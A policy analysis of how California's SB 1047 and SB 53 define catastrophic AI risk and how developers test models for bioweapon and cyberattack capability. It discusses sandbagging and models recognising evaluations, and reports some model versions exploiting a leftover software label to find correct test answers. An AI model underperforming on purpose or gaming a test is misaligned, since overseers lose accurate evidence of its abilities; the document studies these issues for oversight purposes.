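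Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", weakens the measure further. Curl notes that the student can rival the teacher while using far less compute. The student is not a copy of the teacher's weights, so it would not have been a derivative under the committee's definition, and its training may use far fewer than 10^26 operations. A company could keep a large teacher private and release a student that falls below every compute threshold. Under SB 53, the company would still have duties for the teacher, but the student would not count as a frontier model. Curl suggests adding the teacher's compute to the student's total, but that would be hard to enforce when the two models belong to different companies and the teacher's compute is secret.

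A law could instead compare what the two versions can do and hold whoever added the dangerous ability responsible. If the original gave no serious help with a weapon even with its refusals removed, and a fine-tuned version did, the fine-tuner would be responsible even if the work had cost only $50,000. That requires testing both versions, which a small company may be unable to do and a criminal would not do. With a compute limit, companies know before they start whether they will have to test anything. Legislators could keep the limit for that purpose and use the difference in ability to decide who is responsible for the harm.

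## Turning the definition into tests, and how sure the tests must be

None of the statutes supplies the tests needed to decide whether a model is dangerous, or which of two companies made it dangerous. Testers cannot stage an attack that kills 50 people, so they have to measure something smaller and safer, then argue that the result is evidence about the harm defined in the law.

### From a listed harm to a decision

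An invented assessment for biological weapons under SB 53 might go through six steps:

1. Listed harm: expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.
2. Scenario: two people with undergraduate science degrees and a modest budget try to produce a known agent.
3. Step where help matters: the assessor judges that such people usually fail because their laboratory work goes wrong and they cannot tell why.
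4. Capability threshold: the developer decides that a model able to give such people significant help needs stronger safeguards.
5. Test: the model diagnoses faults in harmless laboratory work, and specialists grade its answers.
6. Decision: above a certain score the developer adds the safeguards, and below it the developer releases the model as planned.

The statute supplies only the first step, and the developer chooses the rest. If the realistic attacker is a well-funded team, the threshold and the test are both set for the wrong people. If the test measures factual knowledge when the difficulty lies in practical work, even a precise score is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone build the weapon.

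A low score is most informative when it measures a step that no attacker can avoid. If neither the attackers nor the model can complete that step, the model's other abilities matter much less. But attackers can find other ways to complete it, such as hiring someone with the missing skill. A high score is also limited evidence, because a model that solves one problem may leave others unsolved.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, recommends a similar starting point. Its January 2025 draft guidance on misuse risk advises developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, estimate the model's likely abilities before building it, and measure the risk before release. The guidance is voluntary, but SB 1047 would have given it some legal weight, because the June text required developers to take measures that were reasonably necessary in light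 of applicable guidance from NIST and other bodies.

### What SB 1047 asked of a testing plan

Under the California Legislature's June 2024 text, a developer without an exemption had to write its testing plan before it began training. The plan had to name specific tests and the results that would provide reasonable assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to one. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for a "reasonable margin for safety" and for outside experts modifying the model, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests.

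A developer that has already seen its model score 55 per cent will be tempted to set the danger threshold at 60. Medical researchers register the aims of a trial in advance for a similar reason. But a plan written before training can miss an ability that nobody expected the model to have. The August amendments required developers to record specific tests before release instead of naming them before training. Calvin explains that testing can be iterative and that developers might be unable to specify the tests at the outset. The change made the plan more realistic, but it also let a developer choose the threshold after seeing the score.

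The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), kept the replication requirement in a weaker form. Developers had to record tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them, "as and when reasonably possible". They had to keep the records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The testing duties no longer mentioned a safety margin or outside experts.

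To replicate a test, a third party needs the questions, the same tools and usually a version of the model without its safeguards. Some questions about weapons are too sensitive to publish. Publishing even the harmless ones can spoil the test, because later models may train on the answers and then score well from memory. In practice, the third party would have to be an organisation that the developer trusts with its model.

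One clause in the June text would have made the standard stricter over time. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable weakness in its testing, and a weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it before release. Weaknesses found by NIST or the state's new Frontier Model Division also counted. Developers would therefore have had to check their own testing for the mistakes their competitors had published.

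### How companies word their thresholds

SB 1047 let developers decide what counts as passing a test, and so do the laws that followed it. Most of the detail comes from the companies' own frameworks, which came before those laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the upper one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the scarce specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judges that need against a fixed baseline, a world with only the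 best AI models of 2023.

The policy's other thresholds concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, and none deals specifically with cyberattacks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that includes existential threats, and says that separate compliance documents address the definition in SB 53. A model could stay below every threshold in the policy and still pose a risk that the statute covers.

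OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented ways of causing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment at both levels, and also during development at the Critical level.

Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. This definition is easier to test than the statutes because it describes an ability and includes no damage figure, though testers must still decide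 how many systems are "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, finds the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objects that it requires a model to automate the work. Models might greatly strengthen human hackers before they can replace them. SB 53 has the same gap, since its entry on cyberattacks leaves out those that a person supervises.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, calls the thresholds "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. All three companies use words such as "significantly", "severe" or "heightened" where a tester would want a number.

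### How large a margin

A safety margin allows for error in the test and for improvement in the model afterwards. SB 1047 required a reasonable margin but didn't specify how to measure it. A developer could measure it in points on a test, so that a model expected to become dangerous at 60 per cent gets stronger safeguards at 50. Google DeepMind's framework measures it partly in time. Its tests have an "alert threshold", which is meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the company tests again.

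Anthropic's 2023 policy set the buffer in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as extra compute. It required a sixfold gap between a tested model and a dangerous one. If effective compute grew fourfold in a year, that buffer would last about 15 months. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step.

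Another problem with the sixfold buffer was that, by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single cheap modification could use up nearly all of it or exceed it several times over. A margin that covers only the next training run is therefore probably too small for a model that other people can modify.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called only for a model to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. The 2026 policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low and does not specify in advance which tests will decide whether it is. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. The earlier fixed buffer was arbitrary, but an outsider could have checked whether the company had kept to it.

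### How sure the developer must be

The wording of the required confidence changed four times between February 2024 and September 2025.

| Text | What the developer had to do | Effect on its task |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Any credible possibility defeats the claim |
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | Provide "reasonable assurance" that there is none | Good evidence is enough, without full or practical certainty |
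| SB 1047, committee version, 18 June 2024 | Name tests that give reasonable assurance of no "unreasonable risk" | Safeguards can make up for a dangerous ability |
| SB 1047, final text | Take "reasonable care" to evaluate whether there is an unreasonable risk | A court examines how well the developer did the work |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Describe its own thresholds and how it assesses them | The developer chooses the standard |

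The first two standards apply to a claim for the exemption that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) abolished, and the others apply to a developer's general duties.

Suppose a developer tests its model well and concludes there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hazardous capability. Under the February text, the developer would probably fail the standard, since it has not excluded that possibility. Under the June text, it could argue that 90 per cent confidence is reasonable assurance. The bill gave no figure for the required level of confidence, and a court might well have wanted more confidence about a mass-casualty weapon than about a theft.

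Under the final text, the 10 per cent figure is only the first step in assessing the risk. The testing procedure was to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a company that kept the model on its own servers and watched for misuse could argue that the risk of actual harm was much lower. A company that intended to publish the weights would have had fewer safeguards to cite. The standard of reasonable care also concerns the developer's conduct, so a company that tested carefully might have met it even if it reached the wrong answer, and a company that released a model without testing would have failed it even if the model was harmless.

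SB 53 leaves more of the decision to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must also cover how the company reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The Carnegie Endowment describes these as requirements whose details companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Two companies could both comply even if only one of them treats a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous capability as crossing its threshold.

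There is a reasonable case for this. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 eases the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late, because it produces evidence for later laws. Companies also hold much of the technical knowledge, and a pass mark written into California law in 2024 would probably be obsolete. But a company that publishes a demanding framework takes on a legal duty that a competitor with a vague one avoids. *Trust but Verify* leaves open how much detail California should expect in these frameworks. If the state accepts vague ones, a company's safest legal choice is to promise as little as possible.

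### Why failing to find an ability is weak evidence

All of these standards depend on how much evidence a negative result provides. One success in a sound test can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers prompted it badly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

Finding no sign of an ability is more reassuring if the tests would usually detect it when present. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is as likely to have the ability as to lack it, and the tests would detect it 70 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that the model has it falls from 50 per cent to 23 per cent (0.15 / 0.65). With a detection rate of 95 per cent, it falls to about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate outside experiments like Greenblatt and colleagues' with password-locked models.

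Statistics gives a firmer answer to a narrower question. Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. With 60 attempts and no successes, the bound is 5 per cent. A bound of 1 per cent takes 300 attempts, and 0.1 per cent takes 3,000.

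Even a 5 per cent success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who can easily try 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The bound is also loose when success is rare for everybody. In the earlier example, a novice had a 2 per cent chance of completing a weapon without a model. Sixty failures with the model would be enough to reject a rise to 6 per cent, but not a rise to 4 per cent, which would still double the novice's chance.

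The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that they represent what an attacker would do. If testers run six tasks ten times each, they have 60 results but have sampled only six tasks. The exact upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is about 39 per cent. Even that bound assumes that the testers drew the six tasks at random from everything an attacker might need, but they usually choose tasks that are safe and easy to grade.

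The bound also does not apply to any other way of eliciting the ability. Asking the unmodified gpt-oss thousands more questions about biological threats would have tightened the bound but would not have shown what the model could do once OpenAI had removed its refusals.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Failing a quick, easy test can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through difficult laboratory work. Once models start to pass, the test can no longer help rule out danger. It can't prove danger either, because knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. If every new model scores 97 per cent, the test also can't show which of them is more capable.

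Developers have reached this point in several areas. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Harder, more realistic tests take longer and cost more, so testers run fewer of them. A quiz can have thousands of questions, but a study in which people spend weeks in a laboratory may have only a few dozen participants. The study measures something much closer to the harm in the statute, but with so few participants its statistical bound is wide. Unless a developer spends a great deal, it can reduce statistical uncertainty only by accepting more uncertainty about how well the test reflects that harm, and vice versa.

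SB 1047's June text required the Frontier Model Division to publish guidance by July 2026 on benchmarks for exemptions claimed before training, and to review that guidance at least every 24 months. Models could also easily outgrow these official benchmarks between reviews.

### Models that suspect a test

A test measures a model's full ability only if the model tries to do well. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and OpenAI lists sandbagging among the areas for which it is developing threat models and evaluations. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could fail a task in the test and still succeed at it in ordinary use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

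A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, and an alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, whereas a capability test examines what it can do. The finding therefore does not show that the model's capability scores were too low, but it weakens one reason for trusting such scores, namely that a model cannot adjust its performance to a test it does not recognise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

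Running more tests doesn't help much here. If a model fails 60 tasks on purpose, the failures share a cause, so they are not independent and the 3/n rule does not apply. Fine-tuning is more promising, but it is much less certain to work as well as it did on Greenblatt and colleagues' small models when a far more capable model chooses to hide an ability. Under SB 1047's June text, a developer could not have ignored the problem, because Anthropic's statement would have made it a foreseeable weakness for any company with a comparable model.

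### Assuming that the threshold is crossed

When tests can no longer rule out an ability, a developer can apply the safeguards as if the model had it, an approach called precautionary classification. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It tightened security and paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The stronger controls had already been in place for over three weeks.

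Anthropic took a similar approach to automated AI research. It kept its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a sabotage risk report for the model, although its policy required such reports only for models above the threshold. It had promised these reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Suppose that safeguards cost C and, if the model is dangerous, prevent an expected loss of L. They are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is greater than C/L. With invented figures of $100 million for C and $10 billion for L, that means any chance above 1 per cent. A developer that puts the chance between 5 and 60 per cent does not need a better estimate before it acts.

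Monitoring uses compute, however, and safeguards block some harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity and expects to refuse some legitimate users as a result. The company applied this margin to its safeguards rather than to the test score.

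If developers classified every new model as dangerous, the threshold would no longer distinguish between models, and companies would have less reason to pay for good tests. They would still need tests for the next threshold up, which requires more expensive safeguards. In the same system card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its model had crossed the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the upper one.

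SB 1047 originally made this kind of caution the default, since its duties applied until a developer could claim an exemption. A company that keeps its weights private might have found it cheaper to accept the duties than to prove that its model lacked a hazardous capability. But assuming the worst means not publishing the weights, so companies that want to publish have the most to gain from a convincing negative result, even though the tests are least able to give them one.

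## Testing for help with weapons that cause mass casualties

American laws on catastrophic risk list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but most of the tests companies publish concern biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, so the company gives biological tests priority and uses their results to judge both kinds of risk. A contagious disease, unlike a chemical weapon, can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, so advice alone helps an attacker less.

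Government agencies do much of the testing for help with chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, that it ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. Since February 2024, it has partnered on nuclear and radiological risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level scores and guidance to protect sensitive nuclear information, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

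Secrecy is sensible here, but it prevents outsiders from checking how much a frontier model helps with a nuclear weapon. Using a model's ability in biology to judge its chemical risk is harder to justify, because a model can improve faster in one science than in the other, and SB 53 covers expert-level help with both biological and chemical weapons.

### Four kinds of evidence

Tests of help with biological weapons range from quizzes to weeks of laboratory work. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

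| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model gives the right answer | Whether a person would know what to ask, understand the answer and manage to use it |
| Planning tasks graded by experts | Whether specialists find a plan or the model's advice accurate and workable | What the person could have planned without the model, and all practical work |
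| Controlled trials on paper | How much better people do with the model than without it | All practical work |
| Laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins | How much better people do at physical tasks with the model than without it | Obtaining materials, and everything that separates a harmless product from a weapon |

Even a laboratory trial falls far short of the harm described in the statutes, since nobody makes anything dangerous and nobody is hurt. It comes closest because it includes a comparison group and tests how well people do hands-on work. It is also by far the most expensive test, and most developers had not run even the cheaper kind of trial by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial.

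### The studies of early 2024

RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI each published a controlled study in January 2024, both done on paper rather than in a laboratory. In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams planned an attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. According to RAND's summary, the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But there were few teams, and differences in their members' skill and approach could easily have hidden a small effect.

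OpenAI tested 100 individuals, 50 of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 of them students who had taken at least one biology course, The Decoder reported. Each looked for the key information needed in a specific scenario. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

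Critics of the statistics objected mainly to a correction that changed what counted as a statistically significant result (Walsh, 2024). Researchers use such corrections when they make many comparisons at once, because some will look significant by chance. The corrections also make real effects easier to miss, so they are a poor choice if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But Walsh also thought that even "mild uplift" might overstate the finding, because the participants only had to find information, not make anything.

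These results are now history. Every model that anyone would use today is far more capable than GPT-4 was then.

### Questions that experts find hard

One response was to write harder questions. In 2025, SecureBio and its collaborators introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. The version OpenAI uses has 322 questions, some with images, written and reviewed by virologists. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select every true statement and no false ones. An expert who judges nine out of ten statements correctly scores zero on that question, which helps explain why 36 virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent.

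Models soon passed that average. By May 2025 Anthropic considered the test saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of its Claude 4 models, had already scored higher than the experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78 per cent in September 2026, about two and a half times the experts' average.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and Reflection says it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A high score shows that a model can diagnose problems that many specialists can't, if someone describes them in a specialist's terms. It doesn't show that a beginner could describe the problems that way or carry out the repair.

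### Claude Opus 4 and its safeguards

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 shows how a company weighs such results. Its policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use these weapons. The protections made the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

The main evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

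The internet group scored 25 per cent on average, the Sonnet group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times the internet group's. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Before the trial, Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was a little below 2.8. But the averages for the internet group and the Opus group each had a margin of 13 points, so the true ratio could well have been above 2.8.

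The trial could have shown that Opus 4 was safe by this measure but not that it was dangerous, because the upper figure could not be reached. The internet group averaged 25 per cent and nobody can score more than 100 per cent, so the ratio could not exceed 4. Anthropic would also have treated a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as significant. If that means a gap of 80 points between the groups, it was impossible too, because the largest possible gap was 75.

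Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and an inconclusive 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 and Sonnet 3.7's score of 18. Deloitte's specialists thought that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that its errors would still have stopped many attackers.

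Anthropic applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Its Frontier Red Team later explained that the company could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. OpenAI made a similar choice with *ChatGPT agent*, which it treated as having "High" biological capability although it had no definitive evidence.

### Beginners in a laboratory

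*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of practical work, which took place that summer. The trial randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, before the groups were formed, some general skills in using language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

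The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included the Claude Opus 4 series. The filters that block dangerous requests were switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

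Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the actual rates were much lower. As a result, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If an assessor thought beforehand that such a doubling was as likely as no effect, the result should lower its probability only from 50 per cent to about 40. The data for the core tasks are consistent with any effect between cutting the chance of completion by three-quarters and multiplying it by 2.6.

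The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 stages, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

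*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also published in February 2026, reported a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also did better than experts on three of the four sets of tasks on which experts had been tested.

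### The models of late 2026

Newer models score higher, but no published laboratory trial has tested them with human participants. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra still rested mainly on written tests. The company used four of these tests for the "High" level, which concerns help for beginners, and Astra passed the threshold on three.

Astra passed one of those tests only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The test has 60 questions about practical knowledge that is rarely written down. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the threshold of 80 per cent, and counting refusals raised its score to 90 per cent. That is a reasonable upper limit, since a modified model might answer the questions Astra now refuses, but the true score could be anywhere between the two figures. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may now be too easy to be useful. It treats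 the model as High as a precaution, and says laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

Astra scored below the threshold for the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, on all four of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI based the thresholds on internal discussions and, for three of the tests, a survey of 14 outside experts, and says it found them difficult to set. OpenAI also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had used a label left in the software to determine how many answers were correct.

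SecureBio tested the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one of the new tests, in which the model carries out a laboratory workflow in simulation, using harmless organisms. A simulation can test whether a model plans and adapts well, but it does not test the physical skill that beginners lack.

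Anthropic has moved on to testing with trained people, because it already treats its best models as able to help beginners make known weapons. It is less clear whether those models reach the company's upper threshold, which concerns well-funded teams and novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below that threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

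For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on harmless scenarios with the model. Specialists graded the reports, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. The model appears to save a lot of time on literature and data but to be poor at identifying which ideas would work.

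Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the upper threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have put it above. An outside assessment of the previous version, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, reaches the same verdict about that version but also criticizes the evidence. Anthropic's finding may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the resources of the model they were compared with.

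### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

People who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored two and a half times as high as plans written without it, but models of its generation made no detectable difference to whether beginners finished their laboratory work.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Deloitte awarded marks for each part of a plan, so a plan that would certainly fail could still score 63 per cent. The main result of the laboratory study counted only people who finished everything. When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress instead, they too found an advantage for the models.

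How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Specialists write the test questions and know which details to include, but a beginner may leave out an important detail or fail to notice that an answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than beginners using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work, though people who used the models more did no better on the task where the researchers could check this.

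Some of what beginners lack is also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. And laboratory results are often unclear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data because existing tests use images selected for scientific papers and may miss that ambiguity.

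One interpretation of this evidence is that written tests overstate the danger because they measure knowledge that was never the main obstacle. If so, a developer that relies on them will restrict useful biology for little gain in safety. The laboratory trial supports this interpretation for beginners using mid-2025 models, but its statistical power was too low for it to be conclusive.

On the other reading, trials lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, and by December 2026 developers had released several generations of stronger models. Their participants could work only during the sessions and had four hours of training in how to use a language model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss further on biology, but nobody had done this with the models in the trial, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.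 A determined group would have more time, and perhaps some training. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests that beginners may be the wrong people to study, though it isn't evidence that Claude made the scientists more capable.

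The two readings mostly concern different models and different users, so both can be right. There is good evidence that written tests exaggerate the help models gave beginners in 2025. For trained people using the models of late 2026, the published evidence consists of small exercises on paper and the judgement of the companies' own experts.

### Which results would meet the legal wording

The standard in SB 53 is whether a model provides "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a weapon, and models have already outperformed experts in several comparisons. If results on the Virology Capabilities Test were enough to meet this standard, Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have met it months before California enacted the law.

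A developer could reply that solving problems in harmless laboratory work is not assistance with a weapon. It could also cite a different test, which asks open-ended questions about published laboratory methods. Astra scored 45 per cent on that test, even with refusals counted as correct, while the expert at the 80th percentile scored 54 per cent. Specialists could provide more direct evidence by grading advice from a model and from a human expert on a relevant problem, without knowing which was which. The expert reviews that companies commission are similar, but they usually have few graders and no human advice for comparison.

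A model can meet the statutory standard without reaching Anthropic's upper threshold, because the statute covers known weapons as well as novel ones. The more relevant finding is therefore that Anthropic's models can meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, although the law also requires a material contribution to the deaths or damage.

SB 1047's June text set a different test, requiring that the harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. A quiz score can't show this, because a quiz has no comparison group working without the model. The trial of Opus 4 had such a group, but its ratio of 2.53 compares the groups' average marks rather than their chances of success. If every plan would have failed, both groups' chances may have been close to zero.

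A laboratory trial measures something nearer to the chance of success, but small effects on single tasks can combine into a large one. Suppose an attacker must complete three independent tasks and a model multiplies the chance of completing each by 1.4. The chance of completing all three then rises by a factor of about 2.7, which a court might well call significant. Hong and colleagues' trial neither shows nor rules out an effect of that size. A similar trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as theirs had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

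Without such a trial, the closest thing to evidence under SB 1047's wording is Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. Under the June text, the safeguards on the released version would not have affected whether the model had a hazardous capability. The statement is a judgement by the company's staff and includes no estimate of how much more likely an attack would be to succeed or how many people it might kill.

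## Testing for cyberattacks and for crimes a model commits on its own

SB 1047 and SB 53 both cover a model's help with weapons, but they treat cyberattacks differently, which affects what a tester has to measure. The California Legislature's June 2024 text of SB 1047 covered attacks on critical infrastructure by a person with a model's help, and dealt with a model's autonomous crimes separately. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts cyberattacks in the same clause as murder, assault, extortion and theft, and counts them only if there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

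To test for the June text's infrastructure entry, researchers would have to compare how well people attack a practice network with and without the model, much as the laboratory trials did with beginners. For SB 53, they can give the model a goal and leave it to work alone. This is cheaper, and AI companies and government testers produced most of the results below this way. A success also counts as evidence under the June text, since a model that can complete an attack alone can presumably help a person complete one. A failure is weaker evidence under that text, because a person might get the model past the step where it got stuck.

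### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are isolated tasks, such as finding and exploiting one weakness in a small practice system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Its estimate six months earlier was a doubling every eight months.

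Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI had limited how much text the models could process. Without that limit, they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. According to AISI, no model could complete any of its expert-level tasks before April 2025. The Decoder reported that about a year later, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on them and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent.

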